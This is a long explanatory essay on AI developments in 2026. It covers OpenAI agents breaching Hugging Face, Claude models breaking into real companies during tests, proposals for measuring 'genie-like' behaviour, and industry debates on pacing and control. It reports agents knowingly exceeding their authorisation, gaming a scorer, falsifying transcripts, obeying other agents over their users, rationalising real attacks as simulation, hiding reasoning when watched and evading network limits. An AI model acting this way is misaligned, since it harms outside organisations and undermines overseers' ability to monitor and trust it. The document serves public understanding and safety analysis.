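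METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. Getting access to the scorer or information about it was a motive for 97, getting solutions or other agents' records for 89, and helping peers for 21. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 and finding solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check the classifications closely, and the two leading motives overlap, since another agent's records might show how the scorer had judged that agent. OpenAI still calls looking up solutions a primary driver, but that can't explain why agents that already had the answer kept going.

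The scorer these agents anticipated did not exist. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so any of them could have passed by submitting it, and the attack did not improve any agent's score.

Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it. METR searched all the transcripts and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

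Agents also took orders from each other. One agent had paused because its user had asked it to attack the test program, not Hugging Face. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents ended their own runs early, or took risks that could make them fail, to get information for the group. OpenAI thinks this cooperation came from training models to work together on shared tasks.

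### Which danger the attack belongs to

The attack was a shortcut that OpenAI's instructions had ruled out, and a genie that followed them to the letter would have given up. The problem resembles King Midas's, but the mistake was in what training had rewarded instead of in the request. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the main model, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and that training had reinforced the habit. When an agent could not both obey the instructions and pass the test, it often tried to pass the test.

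Nobody at OpenAI wanted to hurt Hugging Face, so the incident did not come from a harmful wish. But a criminal could have obtained much the same attack by telling obedient agents to target Hugging Face. OpenAI warns that other people may use such abilities deliberately as they become more widely available.

Loss of control fits better, but only in part. Earlier agents had built a message board in May and June. In early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected service after an outage, which erased the board, but the people in charge did not understand what it had been. Agents made a new one within about a day of the tests resuming. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Wiener had worried that people would not know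 when to press the off switch, and that is roughly what happened. Once people knew, they were able to cut the agents off. No agent defeated a human order to stop, so the incident falls short of full loss of control.

OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It had improved its monitors with hindsight by then, so the earlier ones might not have done as well, but in July it was not running any monitors on these tests. On this account, it seems that better precautions could have prevented the failure. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. One of the outside investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

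METR's evidence partly supports both views. Agents researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsified entries METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents meant to fool the automated scorer and rarely showed interest in deceiving people. They also did not alter their written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. Monitoring might well have worked in July, but it would be much less reliable against agents that learned to disguise their reasoning too.

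### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations, in six runs dating back to April. The models had been playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

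| Model | What it did | When the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems ran | Talked itself into believing it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

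These cases are closer to a badly worded wish, although the request included a false statement rather than omitting a clause. An actor who fires a gun after the crew tell him it holds blanks has made a reasonable mistake. Anthropic reads the incidents similarly, as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal.

That defence is strongest for the start of each run. But Opus 4.7 saw evidence that its situation was real and decided that it must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", then took the date on the computers, 2026, as evidence that someone had staged everything. Anthropic noted that only the newest model stopped by itself, but cautioned that three unplanned incidents are not a controlled comparison.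 Anthropic was also judging its own product, though it was arranging for METR to review the incidents.

The faulty tests explain how Claude reached real companies, and the impossible tasks help explain why OpenAI's agents began looking for ways to cheat. Neither explains why agents continued after recognising that they had left the exercise. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, Meta later admitted that its own AI systems had also gone rogue.

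### Measuring how genie-like an agent is

Five days before their Guardian essay, Schneier posted a longer article with Raghavan, *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, which proposed a way to measure this kind of behaviour. The genie coefficient would measure the gap between what a user asked an AI system to do and what the system did. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which measures how far an income distribution is from perfect equality.

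Schneier and Raghavan describe two kinds of genie. The Dionysus genie, named after the god who granted Midas his wish, misreads the request. Asked to deal with spam calls, it changes your phone number. The golem genie, named after the clay guardian of Prague, understands the request but disregards the harm it does to everything around it. Asked to buy a concert ticket, it poses as millions of buyers and crowds out everyone else. A single task can go wrong in both ways. Neither category includes ordinary errors, such as fetching the wrong quarter's sales figures, or cases in which an outsider tricks the system.

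The standard is what a reasonable person would take the request to mean, and human judges would have to decide that. Test tasks would contain tempting shortcuts, and some would have no honest solution. Testers would score the two kinds of genie separately and together, judge a system by its worst behaviour, and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. They would also have to measure whether the system did its job, because otherwise one that refused everything would get a perfect score.

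Weighting failures by harm can reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that one agent misreads 50 requests in 1,000 at a cost of $10 each, while another misbehaves once in 1,000 and causes $100,000 of damage. The first agent fails 50 times as often, but its failures cost an average of 50 cents per request, compared with $100 for the second.

Judging by the worst behaviour is harder in practice, because the worst failures may be very rare. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. If every run were equally likely to involve one, a test of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any. A company could improve its worst score by testing less, unless the benchmark fixed the number of runs.

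ExploitGym already had several of the features that Schneier and Raghavan recommend, including impossible tasks and strong temptations. They want such tests to run inside a safe copy of a real system, but OpenAI and Anthropic both thought they had sealed their tests off. Clive Robinson, a reader who commented on the article, doubted that testers would use walled-off copies. He predicted that they would test on live, connected systems instead because of the size of real systems.

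EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026), a newsletter article by a software developer, objects that people have discussed intent and tried to measure it since ChatGPT appeared. Schneier and Raghavan partly concede this, since they list existing tests for cheating by coding agents and for the use of forbidden tools, but they think nothing yet ties these tests together. The article's larger objection is that the idea is incomplete, because an agent can do surprising damage only if somebody gave it the authority. It adds that people routinely give software their bank login and every password, which they would never give a new assistant. The article calls for tests of whether an agent asks for approval before it takes a consequential new power, and for hard limits on what it can do.

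That addition is useful, and the break-ins support it. But it is a little unfair to the original proposal, which would run the same model under different limits to find out which ones work. Hard limits alone would not be enough, because OpenAI's agents acquired powers nobody had knowingly given them.

### The Two Genie Game

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) analyses a genie that, unlike the Dionysus and golem genies, sets out to deceive the person making the wish. A village has two genies. Westly, the deceiver, always claims to have granted the wish and does whatever will make the wisher believe it. Eastly first checks what harm the wish would do, and may ask questions, propose a change or refuse. Westly is an extreme version of a model that developers train on people's approval. OpenAI's agents resembled Westly in one respect, since they put more effort into convincing the scorer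 than into solving the task.

Lewis-Sandy asks whether villagers would switch to Eastly voluntarily. He assumes that wishers can eventually tell when a wish was not really granted, that they talk to one another, that the village never forgets past harm, and that news spreads widely enough for each person to get a fair picture. He also assumes that the village's resources only shrink, so it has limited time to learn.

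A villager compares how satisfied the two genies' users seem. Eastly's apparent advantage is its real advantage minus its undeserved reputation for stalling and Westly's exaggeration. As more people use Eastly, villagers correct both errors by talking to each other. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the apparent advantage is 10*X* − 4, where *X* is the share of villagers using Eastly. Eastly then seems better only when more than 40% of villagers use it. When a Westly user meets an Eastly user, the chance that the Westly user switches is 1/(1 + e^(−*D*)), where *D* is the apparent advantage. This is about 2% when hardly anyone uses Eastly and more than 99% when nearly everyone does.

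One of the model's conditions for Eastly to be favoured is that its advantage at any share *X* at least makes up for its disadvantage at 1 − *X*. In the example, the two always add to 2, so the condition holds. A single Eastly user is then more likely to convert a Westly village than a single Westly user is to convert an Eastly one. But below 40% only luck can move the village toward Eastly, and a long run of luck is much less likely in a large village than in a small one. Lewis-Sandy therefore finds that the switch happens in time only if the community is small enough. People who repeat one another's opinions count as fewer independent voices in this measure of size.

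Even if every villager switches to Eastly, the village may not be safe. Eastly can always refuse a wish or grant it as asked, so it never chooses an action that its own audit scores as worse than either. But the audit may give too little weight to harms the villagers care about, or miss harms that appear decades later. Once everyone uses Eastly, there are no non-users left for comparison, and the model includes no way for villagers to switch back.

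A computer has checked much of the algebra, but Lewis-Sandy assumes part of the argument about how long the switch takes, and he has no data from real users. He also makes the strong assumption that wishers can recognise a failure. In July, those harmed were outsiders who had made no wish, and neither of the two breached organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. If victims don't know what happened, they can't warn anyone, and Westly keeps its customers longer than the model predicts.

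### Do present models take wishes literally?

Current AI agents mostly understand what they are asked to do, but they can still use unexpected methods or act outside what the user authorised. Schneier and Raghavan describe how the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. Fable found the bug, but it also opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool and started a local web server, none of which he had asked for. Similarly, OpenAI's agents could state exactly what their user had authorised while they were attacking something else.

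This supports Pinker's view that a capable AI would not cause harm through simple misunderstanding, but it weakens much of the reassurance he drew from that view. Bensinger's essay had argued that a genie might know what people meant without caring. In July, hundreds of agents knew that an action was outside their task and took it anyway. Yudkowsky's outcome pump seemed to need an endless list of extra clauses. OpenAI had included the clause that mattered, but agents that understood it still looked for ways around it. Better wording is therefore a weaker remedy than the old stories suggest. Training that rewards a model for stopping when it can't succeed honestly probably matters more, and OpenAI says it is now expanding such training.

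The break-ins are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, because the agents had impossible tasks, very large computing budgets and reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. That is good news for ordinary users, but it doesn't show that the underlying model is any less inclined to pursue a passing score.

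Some agents refused, some avoided particular tactics on ethical grounds, and others gave up their own chance of success to help the group, so the break-ins do not confirm the darkest version of the older argument, in which a machine pursues one alien goal at any cost. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse under other conditions. OpenAI seems to have trained agents that aimed partly to do what users intend and partly to pass, and when an honest solution was out of reach, they usually put passing first.

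## September and October 2026: the industry divides over slowing down

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they might be unable to control, according to Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*. Days later, Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, that developers across the industry should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The heads of Meta and Nvidia did not endorse it, and President Trump called the warnings a hoax.

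### Why Amodei wanted more time

Pacing means deliberately developing the most capable AI more slowly than possible, without stopping. Amodei gave two reasons for it. First, AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and its progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, the break-in at Hugging Face alarmed him. It did little damage, but he thought agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

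Amodei gave no calculation to support those dates. In July, Hugging Face shut the agents out within about two days, and a lasting botnet would need agents much better at hiding and copying themselves. His general point doesn't depend on the dates, though. If AI systems gain abilities faster than they become reliable, the same fault will do more damage each time it recurs.

Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive or attack anyone, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show far more about what goes wrong. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. This reasoning is convenient for his company, which kept growing in the meantime,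 but the July attack supports it, since OpenAI could not have learned how training reinforces cheating from a model too weak to cheat.

Slowing down would also lead to deaths that advanced AI could have prevented. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If advanced AI would save 2 million lives a year (an invented figure), a one-year delay would lead to 2 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by 0.025 percentage points would save the same number of lives on average. Anyone who puts the danger near Carlsmith's 5% will probably think a year of safety work could reduce it by that much. But the year might not reduce the risk at all if companies wasted it, or if a more careless rival used it to overtake them.

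Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent access to its offices and systems. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China's.

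Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. The hardest would substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, or even pause it. He called a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable" in a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

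### Evaluators with desks and badges

Anthropic immediately committed to outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to follow. Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company follows the training and safety practices it claims to, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

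METR and Redwood had only six days at OpenAI to investigate the July attack. A permanent team could follow a model through training and notice when a company left something out of its account of an incident.

On 15 October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described how this works at Anthropic. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

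These terms are better than critics had reason to expect. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. But the companies still choose their own evaluators. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that until companies make firm public commitments, such auditing is voluntary and under the companies' control. Evaluators also only verify and report, so someone else has to decide whether to stop a training run.

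### The leaders who agreed

Altman wrote that pacing had been a main subject at OpenAI for weeks. He wanted progress to remain rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*). ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*, an Israeli news report, adds that OpenAI now prepares a safety case before any training run it expects to raise a model's abilities considerably. A safety case is a written argument for why it is safe to proceed and what monitoring will be needed. Altman considered even a 10% risk of catastrophe unacceptable. He supported federal safety rules but said companies need not wait for them. Gonzalez (2026), in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*, reported that he also called for a compact between Washington and Beijing and said OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google.

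Musk reposted the essay with the words "Dario is right". His own proposal would give rival companies a week or two to examine each new model before release. He doubts that government officials understand the technology well enough to judge a model, while competitors have the skill and a reason to keep one another honest. They also have a reason to exaggerate a rival's faults and delay its product, so someone neutral would have to settle disputes.

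Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but it would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

Hassabis agreed with Amodei's direction but thought the details needed work. In July he had warned that AI was advancing faster than researchers' understanding of it, and that cyber, biological and nuclear risks were growing. He wants a standards body to test frontier models before release. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. He expects the AI industry to pay for the body, because it would need top engineers and a lot of computing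 power. Industry funding may be the quickest way to hire competent testers, but it would make them financially dependent on the companies they test.

Nadella, who had said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI, now wrote that AI was not worth pursuing unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control. He welcomed deliberate pacing and embedded evaluators but objected to a handful of organisations running the effort. He wanted other countries, companies and universities to have a say.

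### Suleyman on treating models as persons

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI development, was more worried about how developers train models to think of themselves. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, published on 16 September, Suleyman (2026) says that AI systems have no feelings, consciousness or preferences. He objects to the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's character, which describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. In his view, a system that learns it may deserve rights will act as if it is entitled to them, and people might be unable to control it.

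Suleyman claims that no model has any experience, and that telling models during training that they may deserve rights makes them harder to switch off. The second claim might be right even if the first is wrong. Metz (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief warns against teaching AI systems to act humanlike*, quotes the cognitive scientist Colin Allen, who thinks machines without a nervous system or the biochemistry of emotion probably can't become fully humanlike. Even so, a model could still imitate a person who resists orders.

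Little evidence supports the claim about training. TRT Haber's *Microsoft*, a Turkish report, says that Suleyman cited the Hugging Face attack and asked readers to imagine how much more dangerous the agents would have been if they had believed their welfare and rights were under attack. The agents came from OpenAI, not Anthropic, and METR's account is that they were trying to pass a test. They broke their limits without claiming any rights, so removing ideas about AI welfare and rights from training would not have prevented the attack. Researchers could test Suleyman's claim by training otherwise identical models with and without the disputed passages and comparing how they respond to a shutdown order.

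### Zuckerberg, Huang and LeCun

Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that every laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to move at the pace safe training requires, and that companies already face "significant liability" for harm. He also cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Huang, who heads the chip company Nvidia, said market forces were already sufficient and no new laws were necessary. He thought each company should wait until it was confident customers would appreciate its product. His advice at a San Francisco conference on 15 September was to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

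LeCun has long objected that control of AI by a few companies is a greater danger than the technology itself. An agreement among the leading laboratories on how fast anyone may advance would be an example of such control.

| Leader | Harm he stresses | Existential danger? | Who should act | What his company has done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Self-improving AI outruns human control | Yes, 25% chance of a very bad outcome | Companies, then democracies, then China too | Admitted METR, paused some risky training, dropped an earlier pause pledge |
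| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Abilities outrun oversight | Yes, signed the 2023 extinction statement | Companies now, with federal rules and a US–China compact | Paused training twice, released GPT-6 Astra, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Loss of control | Yes, 10% to 20% | Rival companies, by reviewing one another's models | Raised $20 billion for infrastructure and AI development |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Cyber, biological and nuclear risks, self-improving AI | Yes, signed the 2023 statement | An industry-funded standards body | Worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Altman |
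| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | AI outside human control, or under a few companies' control | Unworried about AGI in 2023, more cautious now | Many countries, companies and universities | Promised a code of conduct for its models |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | AI that believes it has rights | Yes, if people can't control it | Developers, under shared norms for training | Formed a superintelligence team in 2025 |
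| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Lost benefits, as he argued in 2017 | Dismissed "doomsday scenarios" in 2017 | Each company, under existing liability | Delayed its Muse model |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Unnecessary laws and delay | Not in his September remarks | Each company, guided by its customers | Sells chips to AI developers |
| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | A few companies controlling AI | No, under 1% | Governments, by leaving open models alone | Founded a start-up to pursue alternatives to language models |

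### Washington and Beijing

Trump said that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought industries could regulate themselves, and Vice President JD Vance told companies to stop if they believed they were building Frankenstein, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. In China, the state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan a Cold War tactic. It accused him of trying to hold back Chinese technology and "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

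Later that month, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House also sponsored a voluntary accord with six American companies. The accord recommends measures similar to Amodei's evaluators, but neither it nor the reporting channel commits anyone to slow down.

### Could an agreement hold?

*Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express tests Amodei's plan against a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a race between two players. In the model, the outcome depends mostly on how much the winner gains, how far apart the players are and how much they would lose if AI escaped control.

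A much simpler example with invented numbers shows why. Two equally good companies compete for a prize worth 10, and each can race or pace. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5 on average. If only one races, it wins. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if both race, 15% if one does and 5% if neither does. Each company loses *L* in a catastrophe.

If its rival paces, a company expects 5 − 0.05*L* from pacing and 10 − 0.15*L* from racing, so pacing is better only if *L* is above 50. If its rival races, the company expects −0.15*L* from pacing and 5 − 0.2*L* from racing, so pacing is better only if *L* is above 100. When *L* is below 50, both companies race, although both would do better if both paced. When it is above 100, each paces whatever the other does. Between 50 and 100, each will pace if it trusts the other to do the same, and embedded evaluators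 could provide that trust.

Doubling the prize doubles both thresholds. When political leaders say that whoever wins with AI wins, they are describing an enormous prize, and a prize that large makes any agreement harder to keep. The companies may also disagree about *L*. If one puts it at 120 and the other at 40, the first paces and the second races.

Vance and David Sacks, Trump's adviser, argued that companies worried about the danger could slow down without asking permission. In the example, one company's restraint cuts the risk from 20% to 15%, which is worth the lost prize only if *L* is above 100. But Anthropic has said that one laboratory pausing would "change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Downes (2026) relays this remark in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary with the same title as Amodei's essay, and doubts that Amodei's measures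 match the danger he describes. If pausing alone left the risk at 20%, racing would be better by 5, however large *L* was. Any company can use that excuse, and if they all do, nobody slows down. The excuse is less convincing from a leading company whose own agents have just broken into someone else's computers, because its restraint directly removes one source of danger.

An agreement between competitors to hold back products may also break antitrust law, which exists to stop companies from restricting supply together. Amodei therefore wants the government to grant a waiver, but Altman thinks companies can start without one.

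China is the harder case. If American developers take an extra year to reach some level of ability and Chinese developers don't slow down, the American lead shrinks by a year, so Amodei's "extra year or two" would require a lead at least that long unless China slowed too or something else held it back. He wants to use controls on advanced chips to hold China back. Anthropic has argued that if the United States leaves loopholes in those controls, Chinese companies could catch up or overtake, and authoritarian governments could then set the rules for AI. The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. In the Leuven model, a greater fear of catastrophe, rather than a shortage of chips, makes the weaker side stop racing. The Toda Peace Institute similarly objected to Amodei's earlier proposals, arguing that countries are unlikely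 to cooperate under rules written to exclude them.

Even if China agreed to a speed limit on AI self-improvement, it would have to prove that it was complying. Amodei compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. Countries can count missiles by satellite, but a data centre where a model trains its successor looks the same from outside as one where it answers users' questions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because countries could not detect them reliably from a distance. On that precedent, an agreement about testing models before release is more realistic than a speed limit, unless both sides let inspectors in.

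Researchers showed restraint at the Asilomar conference of 1975, where they worked out safety limits for the new DNA technologies. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites that success but argues that commercial rivals rarely behave as scientific ones do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute considers the necessary cooperation between companies and governments "highly unrealistic" at present.

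These objections are stronger against an immediate global slowdown than against preparing for one. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers signed an open letter in the summer asking the government to support the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, endorse that narrower aim in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They want the government to choose policies that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

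### Liability for harms nobody could pay for

Zuckerberg's argument from liability works well for ordinary damage. For example, a company worth $1 trillion might save $2 billion by skipping a safety test. If skipping it creates a 10% chance of $100 billion in damage, the company would pay $10 billion on average, so it would run the test.

Now suppose that skipping the test creates a 0.1% chance of $10 trillion in damage. The average harm is again $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth. Its own average loss is therefore $1 billion, and it saves money by skipping the test. This would be true even if courts worked perfectly, and nobody could sue if everyone died.

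A victim also can't go to court without knowing what happened, and two of the organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed. Liability depends on the damage a company has done, even if the incident reveals a much greater danger. Hugging Face could claim little from OpenAI compared with the damage Amodei thinks a more capable group of agents might do.

The market forces Huang cites have a similar gap, because customers can punish a company for a product that fails them but have less reason to punish it for harming strangers. Governments could fine companies for near misses or require insurance, though no insurer could cover $10 trillion either. Those remedies are also new regulations of the kind Huang considers unnecessary. Wachter recommends more liability, and it complements rules made in advance well, but it can't replace them for the largest harms.

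### Who would gain from slowing down

Vance said the companies' request for regulation seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. The conservative magazine National Review warned that the government would entrench Anthropic and OpenAI as virtual utilities. Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected that a few powerful laboratories from one country would set standards for everyone "behind an antitrust waiver". These complaints revive the 2023 accusation of regulatory capture.

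Whether slowing down favours the leading companies depends on the rule. A cap that applies only to the most capable models would hold back OpenAI and Anthropic while others caught up. A cap on everyone's rate of improvement would keep the current ranking. Expensive audits for every developer would hurt the smallest ones most. Amodei says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests he doesn't want followers to catch up. Gomez's objection is a good reason to exempt weaker models and let outsiders help write the standards, but it doesn't show that the strongest models are safe enough to develop at full speed.

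Anthropic also has money at stake. It is preparing to go public at a valuation that The New Indian Express expects to exceed $2 trillion, and a reputation for care might please investors and customers. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because the timing would be unwise, and that a private company can make decisions that don't serve its shareholders. Companies on the other side have interests too. Nvidia earns more when its customers race, and Meta would have to follow any limits its rivals helped to design.

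A speaker's interests affect how much a statement should persuade us. Suppose someone thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being serious, and that a company head would be 90% likely to warn about it if it were serious and 45% likely if it were not. Hearing the warning should raise her estimate to about 18%. If she then learns that he profits from warnings and was 90% likely to give this one in either case, her estimate should return to 10%. It should not fall lower, because a warning he was equally likely to give in either case is no evidence that the danger isn't serious. She needs evidence that doesn't depend on his word, such as METR's findings about the July attack or a sacrifice he would not make for publicity.

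### Words and conduct

In mid-September, TechRadar observed that no company backing Amodei's proposal had named a future model that it would delay. Nobody had said whether slowing down meant an extra week of testing or six months between model generations. Altman wants AI to progress more slowly than it otherwise could, but that would be hard to verify because nobody can observe how fast it would have progressed. According to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, doubts that anyone can measure the frontier but still prefers pacing to a pause.

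Both leading companies had already weakened their promises to stop. In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that OpenAI's safety framework has, since 2025, allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. These clauses fit the race example, because each company will hold back only while its rivals do. They also make Amodei's appeal for coordination easier to understand, since he was asking for the conditions under which his own company would be willing to stop.

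The companies nevertheless paused some of their own work. In August, OpenAI stopped much of its development work for two weeks and held back its largest training run for longer, while it strengthened its security. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Rodriguez reports that about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the same month. All three releases came before Amodei's essay, so they don't contradict a promise to slow down, but Astra's release shows how much uncertainty OpenAI would accept after a pause.

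OpenAI's conduct after the essay is better evidence. On 20 September, one of its agents got around internet restrictions during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Astra was a named product with a release date, the kind of detail TechRadar had found missing two weeks earlier.

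Both decisions followed specific failures. They show that OpenAI will stop when it catches a model misbehaving, even at considerable sacrifice, but Amodei had asked companies to slow down before they find such a problem. He admits that his own strategy of leading the field helps Anthropic persuade other companies to copy its safety practices but also speeds everyone up. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic could set a good example from second place.

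Investment plans suggest that major AI companies don't expect a long slowdown. In the spring, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other long-term assets in 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. At the end of September, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. More computers don't necessarily mean reckless training, since companies also use them to serve customers and run safety tests. But a company that has borrowed or raised money to build a data centre loses money while the machines sit idle, so pausing becomes more expensive as companies build more.

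## November 2026: whether people should hand decisions to superintelligence

The September proposals aimed to stop AI from causing damage or escaping control. In November, the heads of the same companies began arguing about whether people should let a superintelligence make their major decisions if it obeyed every order, wished them well and judged better than they did. The industry calls that choice a handover. Unlike loss of control, a handover is voluntary, at least at first.

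### Altman and Wang reject a handover

In August, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that people should "deeply control the future". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026) reports that he also worried that fear of runaway AI could lead people to trade "a lot of liberty for safety", leaving a few companies in charge. In early November, he wrote on X that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence. He added that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

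On 18 November, Altman spoke at the DealBook Summit with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that both considered giving control to AI a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards. It also reports that Altman said people could give up control by accident or by design. Brockman said one practical obstacle is that more advanced models may do more of their computation without writing out the reasoning that developers monitor, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

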